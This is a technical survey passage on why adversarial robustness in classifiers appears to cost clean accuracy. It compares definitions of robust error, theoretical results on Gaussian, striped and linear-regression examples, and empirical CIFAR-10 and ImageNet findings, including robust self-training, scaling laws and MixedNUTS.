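The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts −1 at x′. This is a mistake under the original-label definition but correct under SCORE, because −1 is by far the more likely label at x′ under the true distribution. The classifier that relies on x₁ still predicts +1 and is wrong about x′ nearly every time. The margin condition fails for more than 99% of inputs here. For a typical input, lowering each weak feature by 0.35 is already enough to change the most likely label.

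The same reversal happens whenever data occur everywhere the attacker can reach, because a Bayes-optimal classifier then has no perturbed-point error. So no theorem about such data can establish a trade-off under the perturbed-point definition if training data are unlimited and the classifier is unrestricted.

Liu gives an example that would be an exception. Within each class, a feature agrees with the label on a fraction f of the inputs and disagrees on the rest. The perturbation swaps these two groups but never moves an input to the other class. Liu states that robust accuracy is then at most f/(1 − f) times the clean error, which has the same form as the bound from Tsipras and colleagues.

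This seems to be a mistake. The exchange only produces other natural inputs of the same class, so a classifier that is right on every natural input would still be right after it, yet Liu's formula would give that classifier a robust accuracy of zero. The algebra gives f/(1 − f) times the clean error as an upper limit on the robust *error*. With f = 0.95 and 99.9% clean accuracy, the robust error would be at most 1.9%, so there is no conflict.

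### Whose label counts after an attack

Suppose the features in the worked example are measurements of some object. On one reading, the attack makes the input a member of the other class. Anyone who saw x′ without knowing about an attacker should predict −1, and a classifier that still outputs +1 goes against strong evidence. On the other reading, the attacker has changed the measurements but not the object, so a classifier that now outputs −1 is wrong.

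These readings use different populations, and which one gives the better answer depends on how often inputs are attacked. Take inputs where x₁ is +1 but the weak features look like class −1. Without an attacker, these inputs come almost entirely from the 5% of class −1 objects whose reliable feature is wrong. If an attacker alters a share q of all inputs as in the proof, they also come from the 95% of class +1 objects whose reliable feature is right. The altered inputs outnumber the others when 0.95q > 0.05(1 − q), or when q is above 5%. Below that, −1 is the better answer even though some attacks succeed.

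For security, the original label is the right standard, because a malicious program does the same damage after its author pads it with harmless code. A low share of attacks doesn't make a system safe, since the attacker chooses which inputs to alter and can concentrate on those where a mistake does the most harm.

The true label at x′ is the right standard for learning a distribution. If the inputs vary naturally and we want accurate probabilities at each of them, a model that ignores the weak features discards the information that would raise its accuracy from 95% to 99.95%. SCORE is designed for this aim, and a security benchmark is a fair test of it only if the margin condition holds.

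Tsipras and colleagues intend the security reading. They choose perturbations that people should be able to ignore, so the object keeps its class. But they accept the other reading for large perturbations. They note in an appendix that the limits they used to produce visible changes in images, such as 0.125 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, are large enough to change the true class.

The theorem could still hold under the perturbed-point definition if people decide the label at x′. If they see only the reliable feature, they will still label x′ as +1, and the Bayes-optimal classifier will be wrong. Suggala and colleagues allowed for this case, in which the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal and the trade-off returns.

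But if the same people had also labeled the dataset, the recorded labels would always match x₁. Then p would be 1, the classifier that uses x₁ alone would be perfect, and the theorem would give no limit. So the argument applies to photographs only if the recorded labels depend partly on something people can't see in the image. This could happen if, for example, the labels came from the search terms used to collect the photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that brittle features of this kind may be why models beat people on some benchmarks.

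They did find that a classifier trained on real images relied on weak features. With standard training, a linear classifier that told 5s from 7s in MNIST gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they used standard training on only the most correlated pixels, the classifier was robust without any adversarial training, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but reduced its robustness. This supports their account of how the trade-off arises, but it doesn't show which label is right at x′.

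### Stripes narrower than the attack

Zhang and colleagues open their TRADES paper with a simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε. All inputs in a stripe have the same label, and the label alternates from one stripe to the next. An attacker who can move an input by ε can therefore push nearly every input into a stripe with the other label.

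| Classifier | Clean error | Original-label robust error | Perturbed-point robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Every classifier has an original-label robust error of at least 50%, because the attacker can shift each input in one stripe right by ε, onto an input with the opposite label.

The trade-off disappears if robust error is measured against the true label at x′, which is unambiguous here because every input that occurs at x′ has the same label. Keeping the label of x still makes sense for security if, for example, x is a sensor reading and the label is the state of a machine, because tampering with the sensor doesn't change the machine's state. But an attacker who can shift the reading by a whole stripe makes it useless, and the constant classifier is the most robust only because the reading no longer helps predict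 the label.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, extend this idea to smooth label probabilities in any number of dimensions. Their "erase-or-retain" mechanism applies when the most likely label switches for a short stretch of width h and then switches back. A classifier can either erase the stretch by predicting the same label throughout, which loses some clean accuracy, or retain it, which lets the attacker push nearby inputs across its edges.

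Whether erasing or retaining the stretch adds less robust error depends on its width, h. If β measures how smooth the label probability is, the probability can move only about h^β away from 50% within the stretch. Erasing the stretch therefore adds error proportional to h^(β+1), while retaining it adds error proportional to the attack limit r. The two are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)), which is the square root of r for β = 1. The most robust classifier erases stretches narrower than this.

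The total increase in error can be surprisingly large for small attacks, since a distribution may contain many such stretches. Zhang, Peng and Yang measure it as the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible clean error. Even if the distribution is fully known, the worst-case gap for an attack limit r is of order r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ is less than 1, where α is larger if the label probability is rarely close to 50%. With β = 1 and α = 0.5 this is r^0.75, so making the attack limit ten times smaller reduces the gap only by a factor of about 5.6.

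A gap of this kind limits robust accuracy without necessarily reducing clean accuracy. They therefore also derive a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest achievable worst-case robust error for each permitted amount of additional clean error. For some attack sizes, any method with the best possible worst-case rate of clean error has a suboptimal rate of robust error. These results again use the original label and assume that data occur everywhere, so they don't carry over to the perturbed-point definition.

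### Linear regression

The two readings are easiest to compare when the task is to predict a number. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the features x are independent standard Gaussians and that y equals ⟨x, θ₀⟩, the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients θ₀, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₀. A model predicts ⟨x, θ⟩, and its loss is the squared error. The attacker may move x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, while y stays the same.

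The best attack moves x along θ, in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. This adds ε‖θ‖ to the absolute error, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. Leaving out a scaling constant, the two risks are

clean risk: S = σ₀² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

adversarial risk: S + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √S + ε²‖θ‖².

The true coefficients θ₀ minimize the clean risk. Smaller coefficients limit how much an attacker can change the prediction, so the adversarial risk is lowest when θ is a shrunken copy of θ₀. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every optimal compromise between the two risks has this form, and that the amount of shrinkage depends on the weight given to clean risk.

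For example, with one feature, θ₀ = 1, σ₀ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true coefficient has a clean risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. The most robust coefficient, about 0.52, lowers the adversarial risk to 1.76 but raises the clean risk to 1.23.

As the number of training examples per coefficient grows without limit, adversarial training approaches the curve of optimal compromises, but the trade-off remains along that curve. Unless θ₀ is zero, every ε above zero also causes some conflict between accuracy and robustness, because there is no equivalent of a margin that could make a small attack harmless.

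The trade-off depends on y staying fixed when x changes to x′. For example, x could be the floor area of a house and y its price. If an attacker falsifies the recorded area, the price stays the same and the formulas apply. If a builder extends the house, the price changes too. The price at x′ is then ⟨x′, θ₀⟩ plus the same noise, so predictions from the true coefficients θ₀ are off only by the noise, whatever x′ is. The true coefficients therefore minimize both risks, so there is no trade-off.

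### Gaussian classes of unequal size

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, return to two labels. The inputs of class +1 have a Gaussian distribution around a point μ, and those of class −1 have the same distribution around −μ. Class +1 makes up a share π of the population. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, which is less than ‖μ‖. With the standard deviation set to 1, their Theorem 4.1 gives the most robust classifier, judged by the original label, as

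sign( ⟨x, μ⟩ · (1 − ε/‖μ‖) − q/2 ), where q = ln( (1 − π)/π ).

Setting ε to zero gives the Bayes-optimal classifier. If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the factor containing ε doesn't change the sign, so the same classifier is best on both measures. If one class is rarer, the robust boundary lies closer to that class's center, or beyond it.

The proof first shows that considering flat boundaries is enough. Of all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when its edge expands by ε. So for any classifier, including a deep network, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and robust error. The best attack on a linear classifier pushes each input straight toward the boundary. This has the same effect as moving the two centers toward each other by ε each,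 which leaves an ordinary classification problem.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Their formula gives the following values, with positions measured along the line through the two centers:

| Classifier | Answers +1 above | Clean accuracy | Original-label robust accuracy | Perturbed-point robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 100% |
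| Most robust by the original label | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 78.8% |

At the Bayes-optimal boundary, the two classes are equally dense when weighted by their sizes. The attacker can push inputs across the boundary from up to half a unit away on either side. At that distance, the common class is twice as dense as the rare one, so moving the boundary toward the rare class prevents more errors than it causes. The Bayes-optimal classifier is slightly less robust than one that always outputs −1, which is right 80% of the time.

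CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so class imbalance can't explain its trade-off in this simple way. With three classes, however, a trade-off can arise even when the classes are balanced. Dobriban and colleagues describe three Gaussian classes in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, where the most robust classifier never outputs the middle class.

The same thing can happen when the classes are equally common. Suppose the centers are at −1, 0 and 1, and the attacker can move an input by 0.4. The Bayes-optimal classifier has 58.9% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has 56.1% clean and 48.4% robust accuracy. The attacker can push middle-class inputs to either side so easily that protecting them loses more robust accuracy on the outer classes than it gains on the middle one. If robust error is measured against the true label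 at x′, there is again no reason to drop the class.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the two-class result to a milder definition that allows a linear classifier to fail on a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Setting ρ to zero recovers the worst-case result. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes the general case, with more than three classes, as open.

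The shape of the classes can matter too. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn to classify from examples in their input. It proves that when the most robust direction for separating the classes is not the most accurate one, adversarial training leaves the transformers' clean error above the Bayes-optimal level, even with infinite data.

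### The lowest possible robust error

All these examples fix a particular distribution. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a formula for any two equally common classes, with input distributions p₀ and p₁. The lowest original-label robust error that any classifier can reach is

½ · [ 1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁) ].

D_ε is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each input of one class is matched with an input of the other. An attacker can move both members of a closer pair to the point halfway between them, where any classifier will get one of the two wrong. Finding the best matching is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here a move of up to 2ε has no penalty, and any longer move has a penalty of 1.

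If ε is zero, the attacker can't change any input, so only pairs of identical inputs add nothing to D_ε, and the formula gives the Bayes-optimal error. If every input has a partner within 2ε, D_ε is zero and no classifier does better than guessing.

The lowest possible robust error can be high even when robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. For Gaussian classes centered at −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1, an attack that can shift inputs by up to 0.5 raises the lowest possible error from 15.9% to 30.9%. But the boundary halfway between the centers minimizes error both with and without the attack, so the most robust classifier loses no clean accuracy.

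The boundary does move when the classes differ in spread. Pydi and Jog solve the case of two Gaussians with the same center and different standard deviations. If these are 2 and 1, the Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the wider class for inputs more than 1.36 from the center. Against perturbations of up to 0.5, the most robust classifier chooses it only beyond 2.35. Switching from the first classifier to the second lowers clean accuracy from 66.1% to 61.1% and raises robust accuracy from 48.1% to 54.5%. So two classes of equal size can have a substantial trade-off, although this one also depends on judging perturbed inputs by their original label.

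Pydi and Jog also applied the formula to real datasets, using the images themselves as the two distributions. They calculated the minimum for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, with and without data augmentation, and concluded from the nonzero values that perfect accuracy under attack is impossible even on the training set.

That conclusion depends on the size of the attack. At 8/255, two images with different labels would have to be within 0.063 of each other in ℓ∞ distance to make some robust error unavoidable. Yang and colleagues found that the closest differently labeled images in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart, so the lowest possible robust error on those images is zero.

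### How far the boundary has to move

A proof that a trade-off exists may still allow it to be tiny. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound its size for two classes and unrestricted classifiers. They compare the boundary of the most robust classifier, judged by the original label, with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Both results assume that the two classes' densities change gradually near the boundary and cross there at a clear angle, so that one class soon becomes distinctly more likely than the other away from it.

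The loss of clean accuracy can shrink much faster than the distance between the boundaries. In the two-class example with shares of 20% and 80%, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the robust threshold from 1.39 to 0.73, close to the Bayes-optimal 0.69. The loss of clean accuracy falls from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.01, because clean error barely changes near its minimum.

Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to the one by Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because the reliable feature takes only two values, so the data don't have the gradually changing density that Morris and colleagues require. The attack is also large, since an ε of 2η is the full distance between the two class averages in every weak feature. An attacker who could move each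 weak feature by only a tenth of that would hardly affect the Bayes-optimal classifier in the worked example. For photographs, nobody knows the constant that multiplies ε in the result by Morris and colleagues, so we can't use it to determine whether 8/255 counts as small.

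## Trade-offs from limited data and limited models

Robust training can lower accuracy even when no perturbation changes the correct answer and a perfectly accurate, perfectly robust model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear regression without noise in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In their setting, each target y equals the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients, and the attacker may only change the input x in ways that leave y the same.

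The target at x′ is then always the same as the target at x, so the usual robust error and SCORE are equal for every model. Pang and colleagues' constant C, which measures how much the target varies within the attacker's reach, is zero. Any trade-off here must therefore have a cause other than the definition of robust error.

The trade-off comes from having fewer training examples than coefficients. Many models then fit the examples perfectly, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Raghunathan and colleagues assume it picks the model whose coefficient vector has the smallest Euclidean length. This assumption stands in for whatever determines which of the many solutions that fit its data a large network reaches in training.

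### A correctly labeled example that does harm

Their simplest case has three features. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The attacker may add or subtract (1, 1, −1), which changes the target by 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Test inputs have independent Gaussian features with mean zero, and the variance is 1 for the first feature and 9 for the second.

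The training example fixes the third coefficient at 1 but carries no information about the other two, so ordinary training sets them to zero. The first coefficient is off by 1, and the average squared error is 1 × 1² = 1.

Robust training adds the perturbed example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1. The first two coefficients must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution sets both to 0.5. This improves the first coefficient, which was 0, but worsens the second, which was correct at 0. Mistakes in the second coefficient count nine times as much because that feature varies more, so the error rises to 1 × 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5.

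| Model | Coefficients | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
| Perturbed example added | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training (see below) | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True coefficients | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

There is a real trade-off between the first two rows, although the last row has no error of either kind. The added example is exactly what SCORE would supply, a perturbed input with the true target at that input. Adding it gives the learner more correct information but makes its predictions worse, so searching over perturbed points does not always extract more from a small sample.

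Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Let v be the change that the extra examples make to the coefficients, w the part of the truth that is still missing afterwards, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. The extra examples reduce the ordinary error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, they are 2.5 and −4, so the error goes up by 1.5.

The harm cannot occur if all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, because the learner's rule and the test error then measure coefficients in the same way. It also cannot occur if the training and perturbed examples together determine every coefficient. In the example, one more training example in a new direction would be enough. The trade-off therefore disappears with more data, unlike those in the theorems of Tsipras and colleagues.

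Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the effect by fitting a smooth curve to a staircase. With few training points, ordinary fitting gives a straight line that is roughly right everywhere. Adding perturbed points forces the curve to be level around each training point, which makes it bend and fit the staircase badly where data are sparse.

### Robust self-training

Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabeled inputs and which several groups had proposed earlier to improve robustness. It first trains an ordinary model on the labeled data, then uses that model to label the unlabeled inputs, and finally trains a new model robustly on both sets.

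In the linear case, this means choosing, from the robust models that fit the labeled data, the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the first two coefficients must still add up to 1, but the method now accounts for the second feature varying more. It sets them to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an error of 0.1.

Under Theorem 2, robust self-training never has higher ordinary error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its ordinary error. The robust models that fit the data form a flat set that includes the true coefficients. Robust self-training picks the model in this set nearest to the ordinary model, with distance measured by prediction error, so it can't end up farther from the true coefficients than the ordinary model is. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabeled data, from which the method can compute how the inputs vary.

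For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with the help of 500,000 unlabeled images from a larger collection. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, so their figures are probably too high by current standards.

| Training | Clean accuracy, labeled data only | Clean accuracy, with unlabeled images | Robust accuracy, labeled data only | Robust accuracy, with unlabeled images |
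|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Ordinary training also improves with the extra images, so the fair comparison is within each column. The gap in clean accuracy shrinks from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, about 40% for both. The robust loss still requires local invariance. Raghunathan and colleagues say it is an open question whether enough unlabeled data would close the gap completely.

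A related method used the same unlabeled images only to penalize changes in the network's output, without the ordinary network's labels. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly lower than that of TRADES without the images. This fits the linear theory, in which staying close to the ordinary model protects accuracy.

They also trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Requiring the same output for every perturbation evidently doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, though a defender of SCORE could reply that rotating a photograph hardly changes its true label distribution.

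### Robustness can take more examples

A simpler possible cause of low robust accuracy is too little training data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally common Gaussian classes with d features. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness against changes of up to ε per feature grows roughly as ε²√d. With substantially fewer, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%.

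Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner reverses the signs of the training examples from the −1 class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each feature by 0.25.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | about 47% |
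| 4 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On ordinary inputs the noise largely cancels out, but an attacker can push every feature in the direction that favors the wrong class. Averaging four examples halves the noise, which is enough for the classifier to withstand the attack. The attack barely changes the true label distribution, because the 10,000 features together still overwhelmingly favor the original class. The original-label and perturbed-point definitions of robust error therefore agree.

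Clean accuracy does not fall in this example, because the learner with four examples does at least as well on both measures. Schmidt and colleagues' result can explain why robust accuracy is low on a dataset large enough for ordinary training. To explain why clean accuracy also falls, we need something like the mechanism of Raghunathan and colleagues.

Real networks fail in the way this theory predicts. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Yang and colleagues later found similar results.

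### Classifiers that are too simple

The set of available classifiers can also force a trade-off, however much data there is. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. The attacker may change each feature by 0.5. With 40,000 features, the classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
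|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of all features | above 99.9% | about 0% |
| Sign of one feature | 51% | 51% |
| Round each feature to ±1, then take the sign of the sum | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

On ordinary inputs, the sum favors the correct label by about 800, with a standard deviation of 200, but the attacker can shift it by 20,000. Using fewer features makes a linear classifier less vulnerable but also less accurate, and Nakkiran proves that this trade-off holds for every classifier that adds up some subset of the features. Rounding undoes the attack completely, but it is not an operation a linear classifier can perform.

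Schmidt and colleagues analyzed nearly the same data and found that the amount of data needed for robustness depends on the classifier. Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no extra examples. This may be why robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, than on CIFAR-10.

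Rounding is easy to compute, so Nakkiran adds a harder case. The input is a string of random bits plus one extra feature that reveals the label, and the attack is just large enough to erase that feature. A classifier that reads the extra feature is perfectly accurate. A perfect robust classifier also exists, but it has to compute the label from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a rule for which this takes exponential time, so the robust classifier is infeasible to run on long inputs.

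Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that these limits apply to deep networks, since such networks can memorize even random labels. The near-perfect fit to attacked training images also suggests that data is the bottleneck. But memorizing 50,000 images and their surroundings is easier than classifying correctly around every image in the population, so a network that does the former might still be too small to do the latter. Nakkiran also mentions that a robust classifier may exist and the data may suffice, yet finding it could take too much computation. Bubeck and co-authors gave an example of this.

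Nakkiran, like Raghunathan and colleagues, assumes that people are accurate and robust, so a classifier that is both must exist. The human labels that Bartoldson and colleagues collected for attacked images suggest that this assumption holds for most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but not all.

### What the SCORE paper concedes

Pang and colleagues accept that scarce data can cause a trade-off under SCORE, but they expect more data to remove it. They say so in a passage headed "Empirical trade-off still exists," which cites Schmidt and colleagues.

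The concession matters more than it seems, because every network on a leaderboard learned from limited data. In the problem of Raghunathan and colleagues, the usual loss also leads to the truth given enough examples, so the reassurance there is not specific to SCORE. The passage does not mention limited models.

### More data and larger networks

The explanations make different predictions. If the loss has the wrong target, a gap should remain however much data and however large a network we use with it. If data or models are the problem, the gap should shrink while the loss stays the same. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink as the labeled training set grew. (They also describe a concurrent theoretical result by Min and co-authors, in which the gap first widens and then closes, so a small study could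 easily mislead.)

Generated images extend the test well beyond the original 50,000. The first three rows below are earlier results that Pang and colleagues list for comparison, the fourth is from Wang and colleagues, and the last is from Bartoldson and colleagues. None of these results used SCORE or its squared-error loss.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
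| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million, better generator | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The training recipes differ in other ways too, but clean accuracy rose by more than 8 points without any change in the definition of robust error. This gain is several times the gain from squared error on CIFAR-10.

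The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues come closest to separating the causes. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from seven generator settings, and fitted the test loss with

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The first term is the cost of a limited model and the second the cost of limited data. Any harm from a wrong target would have to be in E, which no amount of scaling removes.

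Converted to robust accuracy, the formula's predictions level off near 90% with perfect generated images, compared with about 74% for their best network. On this estimate, limited data, image quality and limited models account for some 16 of the 26 points between that network and perfect robust accuracy. The other 10 may have several causes, including images that no longer show their original class. The formula is fitted to the TRADES loss, which combines clean and robust performance, so it does not separately predict the gap in clean accuracy. Scaling alone is also impractical, since matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

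### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

Clean accuracy can also improve without retraining. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages the probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, with weight α on the robust network. It assigns 100% probability to the ordinary network's answer. If the robust network's top label leads its runner-up by a probability of at least (1 − α)/α, the combined model outputs that label, whatever the ordinary network's answer.

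With α = 0.6, for example, the required lead is 0.67. Suppose an attack makes the ordinary network give 1.0 to "dog", while the robust network gives 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 0.54 and "dog" 0.46, so the attack fails. When the robust network's lead is small, the ordinary network determines the answer, which is usually right on unmodified images.

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident in their correct predictions, even on attacked images, than in their incorrect predictions on clean images. MixedNUTS widens this gap in confidence by transforming the robust network's raw outputs with a formula that has three adjustable parameters. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

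| Dataset | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

The mixture recovers between a third and a half of the missing clean accuracy and loses 0.9 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to their method, because blocked gradients would otherwise have made the CIFAR-100 mixture look about a point more robust. These accuracies are all measured against the original label. Under the usual definition, then, a network could have clean accuracy well above the robust CIFAR-100 network's 75% with roughly the same robustness.

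The ordinary networks had learned from large additional datasets, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment. They trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of TRADES's β, then mixed the one trained without a robustness penalty with the most robust one. On 1,000 test images, the mixtures had clearly better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than the single networks. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture was no better than the smaller one, probably because its training schedule didn't suit its size. Adding parameters therefore doesn't help much by itself, and it also matters how they are trained.

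### The gap today

Bunzel's 2026 survey shows the same trend. The mean clean accuracy of newly published robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023, then fell to 91.42% in 2024, the last year with entries. On ImageNet, it rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024. One robust ImageNet model exceeds the reference accuracy for its architecture by 0.39 points, but Bunzel took the ImageNet references from an older training recipe that newer ones have surpassed.

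Even if the gap shrinks with more data, the definition of robust error could still be its cause. If copied labels are noisy, as Dong and colleagues argue, they do more damage when data are scarce, so more data would also shrink a gap caused by wrong targets. Separating the two explanations would require training the same network at several dataset sizes, once with the target at x and once with an estimate of the target at x′. If limited data are the whole problem, both versions should lose about the same clean accuracy at every size.
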